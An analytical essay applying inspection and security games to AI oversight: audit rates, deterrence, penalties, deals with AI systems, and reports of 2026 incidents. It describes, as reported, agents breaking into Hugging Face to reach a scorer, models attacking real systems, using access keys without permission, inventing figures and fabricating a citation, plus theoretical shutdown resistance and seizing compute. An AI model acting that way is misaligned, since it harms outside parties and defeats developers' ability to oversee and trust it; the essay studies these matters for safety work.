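If the thief gained 12 from A and 3 from B, each gain would be three times the developer's loss, so the equilibrium plan would be the same as the maximin plan. The theorem of Khan and colleagues covers such games. Other authors call them *strictly competitive*, meaning that no change of mixed strategies can help one player without hurting the other. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009), had already proved the theorem for games with finitely many choices.

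One of the two proofs by Adler and colleagues starts by rescaling the developer's losses and the model's gains so that both run from 0 to 1. Both must reach 1 in the same squares of the payoff table, and 0 in the same squares, or some change would help one player without hurting the other. Suppose the loss and gain differ somewhere, and take the square where they differ most. If both players gradually shift their probabilities from a square where the loss and gain are both 0 to one where they are both 1, at some point the developer's expected loss equals its loss in that square. Because the game is strictly competitive, the model's expected gain must match its gain there too, so this mixture has the same gap between loss and gain as the square. But the mixture's gap is an average that includes a square with no gap, so it must be smaller than the largest gap. This contradiction shows that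 the rescaled loss and gain are equal in every square.

Some authors call a game strictly competitive if the players rank the definite outcomes in opposite orders, regardless of how they rank mixtures of those outcomes. Adler and colleagues dismiss the resulting larger class of games as of no interest, but a developer may know little more than the order of the outcomes, and that order does not determine the audit plan. For example, a model that gains 1.1 from A and 1 from B ranks the outcomes in the reverse order from the developer, but the equilibrium plan is to audit A only 52 percent of the time.

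The equilibrium can stay the same even if the model's payoffs aren't an exact rescaling of the developer's. Suppose an audit of A delays the model's other work and lowers its payoff by 2, whether or not it has committed a violation. The model cannot change where the developer audits, so this loss does not affect its choices. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes a wider class of "strategically zero-sum" games, due to Moulin and Vial, which allows for additions of this kind.

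### A caught violation that hurts both sides

In many inspections, a caught violation leaves both sides worse off than honest work would have. The violator pays a penalty, and the inspector has failed to keep the other side honest. Von Stengel extends his version of Dresher's game to this case. Suppose that two periods and one audit remain, and that a missed violation is worth −1 to the developer and +1 to the model. A caught violation costs the developer 1/2 and the model 1. The payoffs, with the developer's first, are:

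| | Model works honestly now | Model violates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer audits now** | −1, +1 | −1/2, −1 |
| **Developer does not audit now** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |

As before, the model can violate safely in the second period if the developer has used its audit, and behaves if the audit remains.

Von Stengel shows in Theorem 3 that each player's equilibrium strategy is the *min-max strategy* for the other player's payoffs, which keeps the other player's best expected payoff as low as possible. The developer therefore calculates its audit probability from the model's payoffs. If the developer audits now with probability *p*, the model's expected payoff is *p* if it works honestly now and 1 − 2*p* if it violates. These are equal at *p* = 1/3.

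To prove the theorem, von Stengel turns this game into two zero-sum games. The first keeps the model's payoffs and makes the developer's payoffs the negative of them, as if the developer gained 1 from catching a violation. In that game the developer audits now with probability 1/3, as in the original game's equilibrium. The second keeps the developer's payoffs and makes the model's payoffs the negative of them, as a developer does when it assumes the model is fully opposed. The developer then expects −*p* if the model works honestly now and −1 + *p*/2 if it violates, so it audits now with probability 2/3.

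The rates differ because an audit changes the model's payoff more than the developer's. Catching an early violation saves the developer only half the damage, so the developer has to audit often to reduce its expected loss. The same audit turns the model's gain of 1 into a loss of 1, so a smaller chance of an audit is enough to deter it.

Von Stengel's proof of his Theorem 6 shows that if some audits remain but too few to cover every period, the game built from the developer's losses always gives a higher probability of auditing in the current period than the other game. The difference can be small. With ten periods and two audits, the probabilities for the first period are 21 and 18 percent.

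As with the thief, the developer's expected loss in equilibrium is the same as under its cautious plan, here 2/3. The lower audit rate helps only if the developer can announce it and so get the model to work honestly in the first period.

The cautious rate of 67 percent also relies on von Stengel's assumption that the model behaves whenever an audit is certain. He shows that a model that loses 1 if caught cannot create a different equilibrium by threatening to violate anyway, but a fully opposed model would carry out the threat. The table shows the developer's expected loss at three audit rates:

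| Probability of auditing now | Model violates now | Model waits, then violates only if no audit remains | Model waits, then violates regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

If the model gives up when an audit is certain, a 67 percent chance of auditing now gives the lowest cap. If it never gives up, the best chance is 50 percent. So a developer that reverses the model's payoffs but still assumes it gives up when an audit is certain does not get the best plan against a fully opposed model.

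### Airports and air marshals

Korzhyk and colleagues found a similar pattern in security games. Police at Los Angeles airport have used such games to place checkpoints and dog teams, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service has used them to assign marshals to flights. The attacker picks one target, and the defender can guard only some of the targets. Each side has its own payoffs for an attack on each target, depending on whether it is guarded. The payoffs need not be opposed, because an attacker may also care about publicity or the cost of the attack. The main assumption is that guarding a target makes an attack on it better for the defender and worse for the attacker.

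Under this assumption, the defender's equilibrium plans are exactly its min-max plans for the attacker's payoffs. In one example, the defender has one guard for three targets. The attacker gets 1 for attacking an unguarded target and 0 for attacking a guarded one. The defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for stopping an attack on the first, second or third target, and 0 if the attack succeeds. In equilibrium, the defender guards each target with probability 1/3. A defender that assumed full opposition would guard them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, in that order.

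The defender's own stakes don't affect its equilibrium plan, because the attacker adjusts how often it strikes each target to offset them. For example, if guarding one target becomes twice as valuable to the defender, and the attacker strikes that target half as often relative to the others, the defender ranks its guard plans as before, so it has no reason to change its plan.

Knowing the attacker's motive can be useful even without an announcement if it rules out some targets. Korzhyk and colleagues give this example:

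| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff if guarded | 0 | −2 |
| Defender's payoff if unguarded | −1 | −3 |
| Attacker's payoff if guarded | 2 | 0 |
| Attacker's payoff if unguarded | 3 | 1 |

A defender that has one guard and assumes the worst will always guard target 2, where an attack would do the most damage. But the attacker always prefers target 1, which is worth at least 2 to it, while target 2 is worth at most 1. The defender therefore loses 1. If it had known the attacker's motive, it could have guarded target 1 and lost nothing. The thief in the first example could respond to more audits on B by moving to A, but this attacker has no reason to switch targets.

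### When the attacker may be watching

An attacker that watches the guards before striking can respond to the defender's plan, so the defender wants the plan that works best after that response. This is the best plan to announce. If the defender doesn't know whether the attacker is watching, it may have to choose between this plan and an equilibrium plan. A developer faces the same choice if it can't tell whether the model has learned the developer's protocol.

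Korzhyk and colleagues prove that if every guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, any plan that is best to announce is also an equilibrium plan. They also show that when the defender is unsure whether the attacker is watching, such a plan remains part of an equilibrium however likely the attacker is to be watching.

The airport meets this condition because each team covers one place at a time. Air marshals don't naturally meet it, because they have to fly complete tours. A marshal could pose as an ordinary passenger on some flights, but would have to promise not to intervene in a hijacking, and the attacker would have to believe that promise.

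When guards must cover targets together, more protection can push the attacker towards a target that is worse for the defender. In one example, a single guard can cover targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. The attacker is never interested in 3 or 4, so the only equilibrium plan is to always guard 1 and 2. The attacker then strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2. But if the defender announces that it will guard the first pair only half the time, target 1 becomes as attractive as target 2, and the defender gets 9.5 if the attacker chooses target 1. (The standard model assumes that an indifferent attacker does what the defender prefers, since a small change to the plan can usually make the attacker prefer it too.) A developer could have a similar problem if its auditors must read two linked files together.

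Korzhyk and colleagues tested how often the two plans conflict by generating 1,000 random games for each combination of settings, with ten targets per game and whole-number payoffs between −10 and 10. For each game, they computed a best plan to announce and checked whether any attacker strategy would make it part of an equilibrium. When the attacker could strike one target and the guards had to cover two or three together, the plan failed this test in fewer than 6 percent of games. The failures disappeared as they allowed more groupings of targets.

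The experiment suggests that a defender facing a single attack can usually use the announced plan without knowing whether the attacker is watching. However, it is weak evidence about any particular AI system, because a developer's losses and a model's gains are not random draws.

### Several targets at once

The result is much less reliable if the attacker can strike several targets at once. In the random games with two or three simultaneous attacks, the announced plan was often not an equilibrium plan, even when each guard covered only one target. This is a serious limitation for AI oversight, because a model could hide flaws in several tasks at the same time.

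Korzhyk and colleagues show how the failure can arise in an example with three targets and one guard:

| | Target A | Targets B and C, each |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's loss if unguarded | 11 | 3 |
| Defender's loss if guarded | 10 | 0 |
| Attacker's gain if unguarded | 3 | 2 |
| Attacker's gain if guarded | 1 | 0 |

With one attack, guarding A two-thirds of the time and B and C one-sixth of the time each is both the best plan to announce and the equilibrium plan. With two attacks, it is still the best plan to announce. It makes A no more attractive than the other targets, so the attacker can strike B and C instead, and the defender's expected loss is 5.

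If the attacker cannot see the plan, however, the defender has little reason to guard A. A guard at A reduces the loss there only from 11 to 10, while a guard at B or C can prevent a loss of 3. In the only equilibrium, the defender guards B half the time and C the other half, and the attacker always strikes A and one of the others. The defender's expected loss is then 12.5. A defender that assumed full opposition would also leave A unguarded, because it would expect an attack on A whatever it did.

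In the two-attack example, guarding A two-thirds of the time still minimises the attacker's best expected gain, but it is no longer the equilibrium plan. Von Stengel's theorem covers repeated violations, but in his game the model gains as much from each successful violation as the developer loses. In the example with three targets, the two sides value the targets differently.

### What full opposition leaves out

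A caught violation that hurts both sides gives them a common interest in avoiding it. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give a formula for separating such common interests from the conflict. They show that any two-player game is the sum of a game in which both players have the same payoffs and a zero-sum game, and that there is only one way to split it. If an outcome is worth *D* to the developer and *M* to the model, the parts are:

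shared part: (*D* + *M*)/2 for each player

opposed part: (*D* − *M*)/2 for the developer and (*M* − *D*)/2 for the model

If a caught violation is worth −1/2 to the developer and −1 to the model, these payoffs split into a shared part of −3/4 each and an opposed part of +1/4 for the developer and −1/4 for the model. Assuming full opposition discards the shared part, so the developer treats the caught violation as a gain of 1/4, even though it would have preferred honest work.

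Applying the split to every square of the earlier two-period game gives a third zero-sum game, with another audit rate:

| Zero-sum game | Developer's payoff from a caught violation | Probability of auditing now |
|---|---|---|
| Built from the developer's losses | −1/2 | 67% |
| Opposed part of the split | +1/4 | 44% |
| Built from the model's gains | +1 | 33% |

A developer that assumes the model is fully opposed therefore also has to decide whether to build the zero-sum game from its own payoffs or the model's. Only a game built from its own payoffs uses the developer's actual losses.

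The middle figure also depends on the units. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, assume that both players measure their payoffs in money and can pay each other. In an example from their shorter paper, two hot-dog vendors earn $400 in total if both go to the beach. Together they could earn $680 if the first went to the beach and the second to the airport, but the second would then make less. The split gives them $440 and $240, so the first vendor pays the second $160 to go to the airport.

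There is no obvious common unit for a developer's payoffs and a model's. Multiplying all the model's payoffs by 10 changes none of its choices, but it lowers the audit rate from the opposed part of the split from 44 to 35 percent. Dividing them by 10 raises the rate to 61 percent. Depending on the units, this method can give any rate between 33 and 67 percent, which are the rates from the other two games.

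Players may have no reason to cooperate even when the shared part of their payoffs is large. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) identifies games that are strategically equivalent both to a common-interest game and to a zero-sum game. For example, suppose the developer can buy faster computers and the model can write tidier code, and each of these choices adds 1 to both players' payoffs. All the payoffs are shared. But if each player gained 1 from its own choice and lost 1 from the other's, the game would be zero-sum and both would still make the same choices.

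## What is lost by assuming that the adversary cannot be deterred?

A developer that assumes full opposition gives up on deterrence. A fully opposed model would commit a violation even if it were certain to be caught, as long as the violation did some damage first, so threats have no effect. Announcing an audit plan doesn't help either, because announcing a strategy gives no advantage in a zero-sum game. But if the model can be deterred, announcing the right audit plan can lead it to work honestly.

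### One audit for two periods

The two-period game from the previous section shows how much this can matter. The developer has one audit, which it uses in the first period with probability *p* and otherwise saves for the second. The model can commit one violation. The payoffs are:

| | Developer | Deterrable model | Fully opposed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No violation** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Undetected violation** | −1 | +1 | +1 |
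| **Detected violation** | −1/2 | −1 | +1/2 |

Against the fully opposed model, the best plan is still *p* = 1/2. The developer's expected payoff is then −3/4 whether the violation comes early or late.

As before, waiting is worth *p* to the deterrable model and an early violation is worth 1 − 2*p*. It therefore waits at the cautious rate of 1/2, and the developer gets −1/2. But any rate above 1/3 makes it wait, so the developer can announce a rate just above 1/3 and get about −1/3 instead.

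Assuming full opposition therefore lowers the developer's payoff by about 0.17 if the model can in fact be deterred. The opposite mistake, announcing a rate of 1/3 to a fully opposed model, lowers the payoff by only about 0.08 in this example, from −3/4 to −5/6.

These figures depend on how much the model loses if it is detected. If it loses *c* instead of 1, the lowest audit rate that makes it wait is 1/(2 + *c*). The developer's expected loss against a deterrable model is also 1/(2 + *c*), because that is the probability that the developer has already used the audit by the second period.

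| Model's loss if detected | Audit rate to announce | Developer's loss if the model is deterrable | Developer's loss if the model is fully opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.95 |

With the cautious plan, the developer's expected loss is 0.50 against any of these deterrable models and 0.75 against a fully opposed one. The developer doesn't need to know *c* to use it, because a 50 percent rate makes every deterrable model wait. Deterrence reduces the developer's loss most when the model has a lot to lose, but misjudging the model also increases the loss most in that case.

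Setting the early audit rate too low is much worse for the developer than setting it too high. If the model would lose 1 from detection and the developer audits early 30 percent of the time instead of 33, the model does better to violate at once, and the developer's expected loss rises from 0.33 to 0.85. Auditing early 36 percent of the time would raise the loss only to 0.36.

### Why the developer has to announce its plan

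The developer cannot get this result by auditing at the same rate without announcing it. If the model were certain to work honestly in the first period, the developer would save its audit for the second, where it would prevent the only violation still possible. A model that anticipated this would violate in the first period. In the equilibrium without a commitment, the model violates early with probability 2/3, and the developer's expected loss is 2/3, twice the loss with an announcement.

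In a 1966 paper on inspection games, Michael Maschler proposed an inspector who commits first. Von Stengel restates this for a single period in his Proposition 1. The inspector announces the audit rate at which the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating, and the inspectee complies. Maschler assumed this response, while von Stengel justifies it by noting that the inspector could otherwise raise the rate slightly.

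The announcement leaves the model's expected payoff in the two-period game unchanged at 1/3. Undetected violations, which benefit the model, fall from 56 to 33 percent of jobs, but detected violations, which hurt it, fall from 22 percent to none, and the two effects cancel out. Full opposition rules out this kind of improvement by definition, because one player can gain only if the other loses.

Von Stengel's Theorem 5 extends the result to any number of periods, audits and planned violations. The model works honestly as long as the developer has an audit left, so an audit never finds a violation. Once the audits run out, the model commits a violation in every remaining period until it has completed the number it planned.

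With ten periods, two audits, one planned violation and the payoffs above, the developer's expected loss is 0.64 if it commits to an announced audit plan and 0.89 if it doesn't. Against a fully opposed model, the best plan can only guarantee an expected loss of at most 0.90. If the model lost 10 instead of 1 when detected, the announced plan would reduce the developer's expected loss to 0.15, because the developer could save an audit for the last period 85 percent of the time.

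The developer may find it hard to keep this commitment, because its auditors must continue checking work they have good reason to believe is honest, and skipping those checks saves money. Von Stengel suggests using a roulette wheel or another random device whose probabilities the other side can verify.

### The penalty paradox

Without a commitment, a harsher penalty may not reduce violations at all. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* derives this result for two AI systems, a *solver* that answers questions and an *auditor* that decides whether to have an answer checked. The solver gets a reward *r*ₐ if its answer passes a check or nobody checks it, and a lower reward *r*ₘ if a check finds misconduct. The solver also gets a benefit Ω from misconduct, perhaps because earlier training rewarded answers that were persuasive but wrong. The auditor gains *catch* for finding misconduct,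 and loses *fp* for a false alarm and *cost* for every audit.

The solver is indifferent when its expected loss from an audit equals its benefit from misconduct:

probability of an audit × (*r*ₐ − *r*ₘ) = Ω.

If *h* is the probability of an honest answer, the auditor is indifferent when

(1 − *h*) × *catch* − *h* × *fp* = *cost*.

Solving these two equations gives the equilibrium:

probability of an audit = Ω / (*r*ₐ − *r*ₘ)

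probability of an honest answer = (*catch* − *cost*) / (*catch* + *fp*)

The solver's penalty appears only in the formula for the audit rate. Suppose Ω = 1, *r*ₐ = 1, *r*ₘ = −1, *catch* = 2, *fp* = 1 and *cost* = 0.5. The auditor checks half of the answers, and half of the answers are honest. If the developer increases the penalty to *r*ₘ = −3, the auditor checks only a quarter of the answers. Half of all answers are still dishonest, so the share with undetected misconduct rises from 25 to 37.5 percent. To get more honest answers, the developer has to change the auditor's rewards. Raising *catch* from 2 to 5 increases the honest share to 75 percent and does not change the audit rate.

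The two-period game has the same property. Without an announcement, the developer's expected loss is 2/3 however much the model would lose from detection. With an announcement, raising the model's loss from 1 to 8 reduces the developer's expected loss from 0.33 to 0.10.

Das and colleagues model an agency that publicly commits to how often it will audit each type of benefit claim and pays for each audit. They prove that harsher penalties for false claims never leave the agency worse off, even if the claimants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for it. If the penalty doubles, the agency can halve its audit rate, keep the expected penalty the same and save on audits. Audits become rarer here too, but because the agency chose the lower rate, it can keep enough of them to deter false claims.

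One of their examples shows how a small change in a plan can make it fail. Half of an agency's claimants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. The penalty for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4, and an audit costs 1. A claimant entitled to 1 gets 1 by telling the truth and 2 − 4*p* on average by lying, where *p* is the probability that the agency audits a higher claim. Lying is therefore more profitable only if the audit rate is below 25 percent. Just above 25 percent, the agency's payoff is about 1.88 per claimant. At exactly 25 percent, claimants entitled to 1 are indifferent, and in the worst case they all lie, which leaves the agency with 0.25. No rate is optimal, because the agency can always do slightly better by lowering the rate closer to 25 percent without reaching it.

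Das and colleagues also consider an agency that adjusts its audits to the claims it receives, for example by threatening to audit everyone if too many people claim the higher payment. If each audit has a cost and penalties rise no more than proportionally with payments, the agency does no better this way than with fixed audit rates.

All these results assume that the penalty for a false claim is at least as large as the payment, so nobody who is sure of being audited gains by lying. The assumption that claimants can be deterred is easy to defend for people who want money, but much harder to defend for an AI system whose aims are unknown.

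### An auditor that stopped auditing

The formulas describe an equilibrium that trained systems may never reach. In the solver–auditor game, the solver has more to gain from misconduct when audits are rare, and the auditor has more to gain from auditing when misconduct is common. Systems that adjust gradually can therefore keep circling the equilibrium instead of settling there. The researchers concluded that a developer should change the rewards during training.

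They tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small language model. One copy, the solver, wrote a program for a coding problem or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, then wrote a test meant to expose a bug or declined to write one. Both were trained with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. After each round of training, a separate algorithm chose the next rewards from eight preset options, favouring those that had recently produced good results on other problems. Results were scored 1 for a correct program that the auditor did not flag, 0.5 for a bug it caught, 0.1 when the solver declined to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed bug.

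At the start, 61.9 percent of the solver's answers were wrong programs. After training on the same number of steps, the shares were:

| Training method | Wrong programs as a share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The solver with changing rewards also learned to decline more often, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. In a separate run, a solver trained alone with a small reward for declining ended up declining 97.5 percent of the time, and only 1 percent of its answers were wrong programs. The solver with changing rewards was more selective. When forced to answer every problem, it failed on 86 percent of the problems it would have declined, compared with 58 percent of all problems.

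The results were more mixed on 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a public test. The solver with changing rewards gave wrong programs 57 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the solver with fixed rewards of 0 or 1. But it solved fewer problems, and it scored lower on the researchers' scale than the original model with no extra training.

The most interesting result for deterrence is that, under the fixed default rewards, the auditor almost stopped writing tests as the solver improved and left fewer bugs to find. Partway through training, it was declining 99.7 percent of the time. Declining was safe because the auditor earned 0.05 if the program was correct and lost nothing if it was wrong, whereas it lost 2 for an invalid test.

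This experiment shows that a trained auditor can lose its incentive to audit as the solver improves. It doesn't test the penalty paradox directly, because the researchers did not vary the solver's penalty while keeping everything else the same. They also ran each method only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between methods. The solver was only making mistakes, so the experiment gives little indication of how a model that was deliberately working against its developer would respond to penalties.

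The researchers propose a safeguard that works like a commitment, although the experiment did not include it. A judge reviews every answer that the auditor flags, along with a random share of the rest. The random draw happens after the auditor decides, and neither system can see it. An auditor that never flags anything therefore risks a penalty for the errors it misses. Random review can deter the solver only if the penalty is large enough compared with the solver's gain and bad answers are penalized sufficiently more often than good ones.

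Social scientists have also studied how people play inspection games in laboratories. Heiko Rauhut's *Higher punishment, less control?* (2009) examines the effect of harsher punishment, while *Encouraging compliance* (2013), by Nosenzo and colleagues, compares bonuses with fines. Before the first inspection, a person can read the rules and guess how a larger fine will affect the inspector. The solver and auditor changed their behaviour only through training, and the researchers say that an "incentive" here need not involve any reasoning about rewards. Experiments with people may therefore be a poor guide to systems like these but a better guide to a model that thinks ahead about penalties.

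### What could an AI system lose?

A developer that detects a violation can retrain the model, restrict it or withdraw it from use. These are penalties only if they set back something the model is trying to achieve. A model with a long-term goal might have a lot to lose from retraining, but not if it expects a newer version to replace it next month anyway.

How well a penalty deters also depends on its size relative to what the model could gain. If an undetected violation is worth *g* to the model and detection carries a penalty of *c*, the developer in the two-period game has to announce an early audit rate of *g*/(2*g* + *c*). With *g* = 10 and *c* = 1, this is 48 percent, barely below the cautious rate of 50 percent. Deterrence therefore helps least against a violation that would achieve the model's goal once and for all, the kind a developer has most reason to fear. It is more promising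 against small violations by a model that expects to go on working.

Running many copies of a model also complicates deterrence. If the copies share a goal, losing one may matter little to the others, so the developer may have to threaten to withdraw them all. A developer that depends on the model for income might be reluctant to carry out that threat, and the model might know this.

### Would it believe an announcement?

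Deterrence also requires the model to believe the developer's announcement. Developers often test models in invented situations, so a model has some reason to doubt what it reads about its own circumstances.

Suppose the model assigns an 80 percent probability to the announced rate being true, and 20 percent to the developer always saving its audit for the second period. With the payoffs in the first table, the developer has to announce 42 percent instead of 33 to make the model wait. The developer's expected loss rises to 0.42, because it has to audit at the rate it announces. If the probability the model assigns to the announcement being true falls to two-thirds, the required rate is 50 percent, and the developer does no better than with the cautious plan. Below two-thirds, even the cautious rate does not deter the model.

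The developer could bluff by announcing more audits than it plans to carry out. This might work for a while, but a model that found out would have good reason to doubt later announcements, even true ones. A safer approach would be for an outside body to select at random what gets audited and publish a record of past audits. Even then, a model that sees only what its developer shows it cannot be sure the record is genuine.

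### Making deals with AI systems

A developer can offer a model a reward instead of threatening it. Suppose that in the two-period game the developer promises to give the reward at the end of the job unless an audit has found a violation. The model then has more to lose, so the promise affects its choice in exactly the same way as a larger penalty. If the model already loses 1 when it is detected, promising a reward that it values at 7 lowers the necessary audit rate from 33 to 10 percent.

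The developer's expected loss from violations then falls from 0.33 to 0.10, so the promise is worthwhile if the developer loses less than 0.23 by keeping it. The developer has to give the reward every time, because in this game the audits deter every violation that they would have found. A deal therefore works best if the reward is valuable to the model and the developer gives up little to provide it. The reward might be computing time for a harmless project, or a promise to store the model instead of deleting it.

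Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a broader proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They would give AI systems the right to own property and make contracts. Their starting point is a game in which humanity and a misaligned AI system each decide whether to attack the other. Humanity's payoff comes first:

| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
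| **Humanity does not attack** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if they lived in peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides are in conflict but not fully opposed, because both prefer peace to mutual attack.

Salib and Goldstein argue that legal rights could make cooperation stable, because trade would give each side a reason to leave the other intact. For example, if trade raised the payoffs from peace to 6,000 each, neither side would gain by attacking an opponent it expected to remain peaceful. But each would still do better to attack if it thought the other was less than 50 percent likely to remain peaceful, so they would need some trust as well as a reason to trade.

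The most basic objection is that none of this works on a fully opposed model. Any deal such a model would accept leaves the developer worse off than no deal. A developer that isn't sure which kind of model it has should therefore avoid offering anything useful in an attack, such as unrestricted computing power.

Another problem is that either side might break its promise. An AI system cannot currently sue a developer that refuses to pay, and a company's new managers might not honour an old agreement. The model's promises may be even less reliable, since retraining could change its aims and a later version might not keep to the deal. Trade is easier when the developer can check what it is getting. For example, if a model offers to reveal a flaw that it hid in a program, the developer can confirm that the flaw is real before paying, though not that the model has revealed every flaw it hid.

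Deals could also encourage the behaviour they are meant to prevent. If a developer rewards models for admitting to hidden aims, training might teach them to claim such aims even when they have none. A model paid not to cause harm also has a reason to appear more dangerous than it is.

Salib and Goldstein's argument is about AI systems of moderate power, which people could still attack successfully. A much more powerful system might take what it wanted without trading. A weaker one might accept the deal and still cheat when it could do so safely, as the deterrable model does once the developer has used its only audit. So even with a good deal, the developer would still need audits, though fewer of them.

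## Do today's AI systems act as if their interests were fully opposed?

Threats and deals can only work on a model that wants something besides the developer's loss. In 2026 several AI systems did real damage, and investigators could read what the systems wrote while doing it. Those records mostly show models trying too hard to finish a task, with little sign that they wanted to hurt anyone. But there is an older theoretical argument that a model can end up opposed to its developer without being hostile.

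### How harmless goals can lead to conflict

Suppose a model's only goal is to prove theorems. That goal doesn't include helping or harming the developer, but the model can prove more theorems with more computing time, and none once the developer switches it off. A model whose goal was to design bridges or earn money would have the same reasons to seek computing time and avoid shutdown. AI safety researchers call this *instrumental convergence*.

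A developer and a model can be fully opposed over shutdown. Suppose the developer suspects a fault, and values switching the model off at 0 and leaving it on at −5. The model's payoff is the number of theorems it proves, which is 0 if it is off and 1,000 if it is on. Its payoff is exactly −200 times the developer's, which meets the strict definition of full opposition in Khan and colleagues' theorem. Any contest with only two possible results is fully opposed if the players disagree about which is better, because the two pairs of payoffs, plotted as points, always lie on a downward-sloping straight line.

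A third outcome can change this. If the developer could repair the fault and restart the model, that might be worth 2 to the developer and 900 theorems to the model, so both would prefer it to a shutdown. But if the repair replaced the model's interest in theorems with another goal, the restarted model would prove none, so the original model would have no reason to prefer a restart to a shutdown.

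Conflict over resources depends on how much the model could use. Suppose it gets 10 of 100 hours of computing time for honest work, and could try to seize all 100 at the risk of ending up with none. A model that values every hour equally would try if its chance of success were above 10 percent, but one with no use for more than 20 hours would need a chance above 50 percent.

Full opposition is therefore a fair approximation when a model has an open-ended goal and a real chance of taking control, and no compromise is available. These are also the situations where a mistake would harm the developer most.

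The counter-argument is that most ways for a model to go wrong do not involve fully opposed interests. A model that flatters its users, invents figures or cheats on tests still needs working computers, as even the theorem prover does, and usually needs its developer to stay in business.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different outcomes. The shared interests are large over a year of ordinary work, but they may hardly affect the model's choice in the one hour when it could take control.

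Hostility should show to some extent in a model's behaviour. A fully opposed model would do damage even when this didn't help with its task, and would have more reason to attack if it learned that the damage was real. A model that cared only about its task would ignore this information, and one with some concern for people would stop doing the damage. But a fully opposed model that suspected it was being watched might imitate either of them.

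### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

In July 2026, the developer OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long series of actions by themselves. During the test, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack.

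Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' reasons. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research. They found that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and had started looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The investigators used AI systems to label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several, and these were among them:

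| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the automatic scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 percent of the agents were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 percent were mainly trying to find solutions or records. None of the motive categories in the analysis involved harming Hugging Face or OpenAI. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They were attacking an outside company largely to learn about this check, which OpenAI had never switched on, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell.

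Some agents passed up chances to do more damage. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using its unauthorised access but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, because it saw huge ethical risks. This restraint is hard to reconcile with full opposition, unless the agents held back to avoid discovery. But such restraint was rare. Many agents recognised the attack was outside their task and carried on, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a person. The agents often reasoned about deceiving automatic checks and only very rarely about deceiving people.

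On an impossible task, an agent either passes or fails, and the developer wants it to fail honestly. The two sides were fully opposed over that one result, even though the agents showed no wish to harm OpenAI. A developer could reasonably treat such agents as opponents when it designs the scorer, without expecting them to go out of their way to delete customers' files. Some agents, however, gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others, which is a problem for a developer that hopes to deter each copy of a model separately.

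The labels in the table need some caution because Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check them in detail. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The broad finding about the scorer is better supported than the percentages because it also fits the agents' messages and projects over several days.

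### Recklessness in other incidents

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about four incidents involving its Claude models. In each, a model was told that a hacking exercise was a simulation, but someone had left the exercise connected to the internet, and the model gained access to real outside systems. Anthropic blamed two faults in the models. They tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

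Anthropic also reran three of the models from points in the original records after changing the evidence in front of them. This is better evidence about motive than reading the records alone:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
- Claude Mythos 5 went on attacking when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
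- An unreleased research model had stopped of its own accord when it realised that its target was real. In most of the reruns, however, it continued.

A fully opposed model should have become more likely to attack as the damage became more certain. Mythos 5 looks indifferent to harm over a worryingly wide range of evidence, but the fact that it stopped at all counts against full opposition.

In September 2026, OpenAI published six more cases alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Most of them again involve a model cutting corners to finish its work. In one case described in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, a user asked for earnings figures, and the model used access keys without permission. When it still could not find the figures, it made them up. In another, a user wanted a source for an answer about lake sizes, so the model uploaded its own file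 and cited it.

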